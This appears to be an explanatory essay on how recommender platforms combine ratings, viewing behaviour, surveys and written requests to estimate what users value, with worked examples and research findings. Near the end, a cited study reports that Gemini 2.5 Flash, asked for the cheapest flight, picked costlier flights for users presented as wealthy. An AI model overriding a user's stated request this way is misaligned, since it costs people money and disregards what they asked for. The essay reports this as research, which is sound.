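| Both, weighted by value-faithfulness alone | 68% |
| Both, with the best weights | 71% |

This is a better defence of clicks than the claim that they show what people really want. A slightly informative signal can deserve a large weight if the platform can predict it precisely. But more data only reduces the noise in the predictions and doesn't make the signal more informative, so as a platform grows, it should shift weight towards the behaviours that reveal more about value.

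In the model, two producers compete for first place, and both can manipulate the ranking by attracting clicks without improving their videos. Manipulation is equally hard for both, so they put in the same effort and the ranking doesn't change. Producers waste their effort, but users lose nothing. This result depends on the equal difficulty and on each video's value being fixed. If a clickbait farm can manufacture clicks more easily than a documentary maker, their efforts won't cancel out.

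Real producers seem to respond to the weights. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Its own researchers found that the heavy weight on anger led to more misinformation and low-quality content. The company also reported, in separate leaked documents, that European political parties felt a change to its algorithm had forced them to be more negative.

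Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They estimated the weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's popular links. This ranking produced more user value than rankings that used Facebook's own weights or weights based on value-faithfulness alone. It also put less misinformation near the top and favoured better-quality sites.

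The researchers, though, defined user value by how closely each reaction correlated with the "love" reaction. Other people can see that reaction, so someone who clicks "love" on a charity appeal for show counts as having valued it. The test therefore supports the formula's handling of noise but can't show that private utility rose. The results on misinformation and site quality are more persuasive, because the formula wasn't designed to improve either.

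### Which errors do ratings and behaviour share?

Combining ratings with behaviour helps most when they go wrong in different ways. Suppose each measure has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging halves the variance if the errors are unrelated, reduces it by a quarter if their correlation is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if they are identical. If the errors tend to point in opposite directions, averaging removes more than half of the variance.

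| Source of error | Ratings | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look good or be kind | Often large | Small |
| Unreliable memory of the experience | Yes | No |
| Giving in to impulse | Small | Often large |
| People who don't respond | Large | Small |
| Influence of the recommender | Displayed scores pull ratings | Recommended titles get more plays |
| Items the person never saw | Missing | Missing |
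| Trying to steer future recommendations | Yes | Yes |

Vanity and impulse probably distort ratings and viewing in opposite directions for some films. In an earlier example, a documentary was worth 3.2 stars to Ana and a comedy 3.9, but she rated them 4.6 and 3.7. Suppose her viewing habits, converted to the same scale, suggest 2.4 for the documentary and 4.3 for the comedy. Averaging these figures with her ratings gives 3.5 and 4.0, which puts the comedy first and comes within 0.3 stars of both true values. Viewing alone would also have put the comedy first, but it would have undervalued the documentary by 0.8 stars.

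Facebook's experience offers some evidence that adding a different kind of signal helps. In 2022 it used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, and added those predictions to its ranking. People's survey ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. People used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so even a rare signal can be useful if it adds information the common ones lack.

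The recommender's own influence is harder to remove, because it affects both records. If the site puts a thriller at the top of Ana's page with a high predicted rating, she is more likely to watch it and likely to rate it higher. The two records then agree partly because of the site's influence, so a platform that treats this agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident. If the site never shows her a film, she will probably neither watch it nor rate it, and no weighting of the two records can show what she would have thought of it.

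## Which ways of asking narrow the gap?

When old records can't show what someone would have thought, a platform can change how it asks, and each change deals with a different error. It might reword the answer choices, hide people's answers, pay for more answers, survey a small sample in private, or let people describe what they want.

| Change | Error it could reduce | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
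| Words in place of stars | Inflated or uneven use of the scale | Opinions of people who don't answer |
| Hidden answers | Audience effect | Uneven use of the scale |
| Payment for reviews | Missing opinions | Audience effect |
| A private survey of a few people | Audience effect, impulse | Opinions of people who ignore surveys |
| Written requests | Wishes that ratings and behaviour don't show | Flattering self-descriptions |

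### Words in place of stars

On the labour market where scores had inflated so much, five stars had come to mean little more than that nothing had gone wrong. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, tested verbal answers there. For 90 days in summer 2018, the site added an optional question to the private ones it usually asked clients when they closed a job. It randomly assigned clients to different versions. The analysis covers 65,662 clients, including a control group that didn't get the extra question.

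| Question | Answers, from lowest to highest | Average, counting from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Compared with other freelancers the client has hired | Six steps from the worst to the best | 3.76 |
| Compared with the client's expectations | Six steps from much worse to beyond anything expected | 3.34 |

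On the numeric version, 80.6% of answers were the highest rating, compared with no more than 35.8% on any verbal version. The numeric and adjective versions asked the same question, so the difference between those two comes from the answer choices alone.

Garg and Johari attribute this to people's dislike of feeling dishonest. Giving mediocre work five stars hardly feels like lying when everybody does it, but calling a mediocre freelancer the best possible one does feel like lying. In the two-score model of reputation inflation, this added discomfort corresponds to a larger benefit $b$ from telling the truth. Doubling $b$ from 0.12 to 0.24 in the earlier example would raise the share of clients who are honest about bad work from 50% to 80%.

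Clients' answers were still flattering, placing over 80% of freelancers above the average of those they had hired. But a scale can be useful even if its answers aren't literally true. Suppose an excellent freelancer gets the top mark from 85% of clients and a merely good one gets it from 80%. A 95% chance of ranking them correctly requires about 310 ratings of each. If a verbal scale lowers those shares to 45% and 25%, about 30 ratings of each are enough.

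But if clients picked words at random, the answers would spread out and carry no information. Garg and Johari therefore judge a scale by how quickly its average scores put sellers in the right order. They collected data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, on how people use different adjectives. In markets simulated from that data, well-chosen scales identified the better sellers substantially faster. The evidence that words make ratings more accurate, and not just more varied, comes largely from those simulations.

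Some of the variety in answers certainly came from inattention. One version of the trial listed the comparisons with other freelancers in random order. Clients chose the first answer 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected if they had read all six. Garg and Johari estimate that at most 10% to 13% of clients didn't read the choices at all.

The verbal answers did not drift upwards during the 90 days, whereas average star ratings on the site rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in their first three months in 2007. However, estimates for clients who answered at least ten times suggest that scores could rise by a full point over a hundred ratings, so verbal answers may also inflate, but more slowly.

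Answers to comparison questions also depend on things other than the quality of the work. Asking clients whether the work was better than expected favours unknown freelancers, because clients expect more from someone with a strong profile. If a film site asked Ana whether a film was better than she expected, her answer would depend partly on the prediction the site had shown her.

### A few seconds' wait

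Changing the buttons can affect ratings even if the labels stay the same. In *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) studied Piki, an app that plays 30-second music clips and requires listeners to choose dislike, like or super-like before the next one plays. Listeners can earn small payments for rating, and some liked every song.

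In February 2021 Piki added timers to its rating buttons. Dislike unlocked after 3 seconds, like after 6 and super-like after 12. Ratings became more negative, and the most generous users no longer liked everything.

The researchers also checked how much each rating depended on the song and how much on the rater. They scored the three buttons 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how much higher a rating tended to be when the song's or the rater's average was one standard deviation higher.

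| | Before timers | After timers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's average for the song | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| The rater's own average for other songs | +0.27 | +0.28 |

After the change, the song mattered nearly twice as much as before, but the rater's generosity still mattered more. The comparison covers 396 users before the change and 1,071 after it, so a different mix of people could account for some of the difference.

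A randomised trial avoided that problem by varying only the wait for the like button, which was 3, 6 or 9 seconds. A longer wait reduced the share of likes, but people mostly switched to super-likes rather than dislikes. After waiting nine seconds, they were apparently willing to wait three more for the super-like button, which saved the song to a playlist.

Timers therefore make ratings depend partly on patience. Someone in a hurry may press "dislike" on a decent song because that button unlocks first. Timers also help public averages more than personal predictions, where the user term $b_u$ already corrects for users who are equally generous to every song. The exception is a listener who used to press "like" on everything. No correction could have ranked that person's songs, so even slightly grudging answers are an improvement.

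### Hiding the answers

Unlike scales and timers, private feedback changes who sees the answer, but it stays candid only while it has no consequence for the person being rated. In the model of reputation inflation, clients lie only to spare the freelancer a loss, so they have no reason to lie if their answers have no effect. They have a reason again once the platform uses the answers to decide which freelancers to promote. Private scores on the labour market began to rise as soon as the site published their averages.

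A platform could rank freelancers by private scores without telling anyone, but clients would probably work it out. Using the private scores for research is safer, for example to find out which kinds of job have the most inflated public scores.

Private answers seem to contain information that public ones lack. Garg and Johari cite a report from oDesk (now Upwork) that private feedback predicted later feedback, even later public feedback, better than public feedback did.

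In their own trial, some of the clients who compared the freelancer with others they had hired also saw a note saying that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Their answers averaged 3.78, against 3.76 without the note, with no detectable difference between the two sets. If worry about harming freelancers had been inflating these answers, the note should have lowered them. The verbal scale may already have removed most of the inflation, or clients may have assumed that an extra private question was harmless, and some probably didn't read the note.

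Hiding answers could also mean fewer of them, since people who review to help or impress other readers would have nobody to write for. Whether hiding them is still worthwhile depends on what the platform needs. Suppose clients rate a freelancer half a star too kindly in public, and individual ratings otherwise vary by one star. The average of a hundred public ratings would typically be off by 0.51 stars, about the same as the average of four private ratings, which would be off by 0.50.

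That comparison favours private answers if clients are kinder to some freelancers than to others. If every freelancer gets the same extra half star, the public ratings still rank them correctly, and a hundred public ratings are much better than four private answers. A film recommender also gains less from accepting fewer answers in exchange for privacy, because it needs many ratings from each member and most film-makers will never notice what one member gave them.

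### Paying for reviews

Paying for reviews is meant to bring in opinions that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Research cited by Garg and Johari found that inducing more reviews on Airbnb produced more negative ones, which suggests that disappointed guests had been less likely to write. But when a seller offers a discount for any review, good or bad, buyers may feel obliged to write something kind. A coupon from the platform creates no such obligation to the host.

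More honest information does not necessarily lead to better choices. Andrey Fradkin and David Holtz tested this in a randomised experiment on Airbnb, reported in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* The platform offered guests a coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews yet. The offer produced more reviews, and they were less favourable on average, but the quality of later stays did not measurably improve.

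One possible reason is that a single early review soon loses its influence. Suppose a flat would average 4.3 stars from its first ten unpaid reviews, and a coupon adds one review of 3 stars. The average drops to about 4.2, which will change few bookings. The paid review could matter more in the first weeks, before the others arrive, but only a few guests book then. If so, payment should be more useful for things that go a long time without reviews, such as obscure books. Payment also doesn't make reviews private, because the host can still read what a paid guest writes.

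### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

A platform can ask a small sample of users in private and use a model to predict how everybody else would answer. Facebook does this with its survey about how well its short videos match viewers' interests.

According to Endigest, a site that summarises engineering blogs, engineers first correct each day's thousands of answers for who received the question and who ignored it, which is similar to weighting ratings by propensity. They then convert each answer to a yes or a no and train a small model to predict it using the main ranking system, which already forecasts several behaviours for every viewer and video. They can then apply the small model to people who have never seen the survey.

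As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose Dev has never answered a survey, and the main system has predicted what he would do with two videos.

| What the viewer does | Surveyed viewers who say such a video matched their interests | Dev's chance of doing this with video A | With video B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes it and taps like | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Finishes it without a like | 45% | 30% | 85% |
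| Skips it | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Dev is more likely to finish video B (95%) than video A (90%), so ranking by completion would put B first. Multiplying his chances by the survey results gives a 62.5% chance that A matches his interests and a 47% chance that B does, so the survey model puts A first.

This works if people who ignore surveys would answer the same way as respondents who behave like them. Suppose Dev ignores surveys and watches dull videos to the end out of politeness to the friends who send them. The model would wrongly predict that he liked the videos, and it would have no survey answers from him to correct the mistake.

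According to Meta, the new model showed people more niche, high-quality videos and increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Viewers still disagree with more than a third of its matches. The unsolved problems Meta lists include bias in how it samples and delivers surveys, and poor service to people with little viewing history.

*Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports similar results from adding another survey-based model to the last stage of ranking on a social media platform. In large randomised tests, engagement and retention rose and people saw less low-quality content. Both accounts come from people who built the systems. They show that a platform can use survey answers without losing business, but not what it would do if the surveys and the engagement figures disagreed.

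The wording of the question limits what any such model can learn. If Ana is asked whether a video matched her interests, she can say yes to a true crime video that left her wishing she had gone to bed. Asking whether it was worth her time would come closer to private utility. Either question interrupts her viewing, which is one reason to ask only a few people at a time.

Facebook also has buttons that let people ask for more or less of something without waiting for a survey. In a 2022 post about them, Meta noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same thing. These answers needn't conflict, since someone may like a post to be kind to the friend who shared it and still not want more like it in their feed. However, the buttons provide far less data than likes and other interactions, which supply billions of examples.

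### Describing tastes in words

Users can explain in a sentence why their scores and clicks disagree, which the scores and clicks alone don't show. If Ana writes that she values documentaries but wants something light on weeknights, the site no longer has to infer why she rates documentaries highly but watches lighter films.

*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compares three ways of representing a person's tastes: the usual table of their interactions with items, a free-form text profile, and features that a language model extracted from that text. For people with little history, predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as histories grew. The extracted features kept most of the text's predictive value. Combining all three representations worked best, so the text evidently did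 not capture everything in the interactions.

The extracted features are also easier for users to check and correct. Ana could read an entry saying that she likes slow war films and tell the site that the entry is wrong, which she couldn't do with the list of numbers $p_u$ in matrix factorisation.

It matters who the text was written for. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that, for people with little history, language models using descriptions of their tastes that they wrote for researchers were competitive with methods based on item ratings. A platform is more likely to have someone's old reviews, which are public. If Ana praises worthy documentaries because her friends will see her reviews, a language model using those reviews will infer that she loves such films, whether or not she does.

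An ordinary test would miss this error because the same people can see her star ratings and her reviews. The test would need her private answers to show whether the text of her reviews had brought the model closer to what she wants.

In 2020 Noveen Sachdeva and Julian McAuley found discrepancies in the gains that earlier papers had reported from adding review text to recommenders. Methods that used the text did not consistently beat strong methods that used only ratings.

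People can also say how much they expect to like a particular film. MovieLens members' guesses about unseen films predicted their later ratings better than trained recommenders did, even though Chen and colleagues trained the recommenders on more than 31 million ratings and updated them with everything each member had rated before guessing. But guessing takes effort for every film, whereas one sentence about weeknights could affect recommendations across the whole catalogue.

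### When a request conflicts with later behaviour

On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced Facebook controls that accept requests in plain language. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. According to Trattner, language models interpret what people write, and recommendations can change within the same session. He adds that Threads, another Meta service, lets people make requests to its algorithm in a public post. As with public reviews, someone may ask for more poetry partly because their followers will see the request.

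Written requests are most useful when they differ from past behaviour. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which describes a system for steering recommendations with such requests, gives the example of a user who wants thoughtful, long history videos but hasn't usually watched them, so their viewing record wouldn't reveal the wish. But the user may keep ignoring history videos after asking for them, and it isn't settled what a platform should do then.

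Meta combines written requests with its existing signals, so later behaviour may gradually outweigh them. Suppose Ana asks for no more true crime, and the site treats her request as equivalent to skipping 20 true-crime videos. Friends then send her some, and she watches them to the end. After $n$ videos, the site estimates her interest as

$$\frac{n}{20+n}$$

If it recommends a topic whenever the estimate reaches 30%, the ninth video brings true crime back. Ana never withdrew her request, and nothing on the screen told her that it had expired. (Meta hasn't published a rule like this one, and the numbers are only for illustration.)

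Trattner argues that platforms should keep an explicit pause or removal in place for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, but can adapt how they respond to a milder request to show less of something. He gives the case of a person who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the person's feed may keep showing material about the illness. He also wants platforms to distinguish between reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice, and to let people correct a misunderstood request.

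A firm rule also has a drawback, because it will keep following Ana's old preference even if she has come to enjoy true crime. The nine videos she finished could be lapses or the start of a real interest, and the site can't tell which from her viewing record. It could ask her whether the request still stands, which would at least leave the decision to her.

When AI models recommend purchases, an inference about the user can override the user's request. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that when users asked for the cheapest flight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose flights averaging $336 for users presented as wealthy and $128 for users presented as poor. The tested models' answers rarely mentioned a trade-off between price and anything else. Setting a numerical price limit nearly eliminated the difference for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

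The result suggests that "at most one true-crime video a day" would be harder to override than "less true crime", though choosing a flight isn't the same as ranking a feed, and price limits are unusually easy to obey. Ana could also check whether the site had complied with the daily limit.

Trattner proposes tests of whether platforms keep their promises, such as whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often. To find out whether requests should fade over time or stay in force, a platform could randomly assign people to one policy or the other, then privately ask both groups a few months later whether their feeds had been worth their time. The comparison would have to include everyone who made a request, even those who had since given up on the service. It wouldn't cover people who never write a request, and for them the platform would still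 have to rely on ratings, viewing and the occasional survey.
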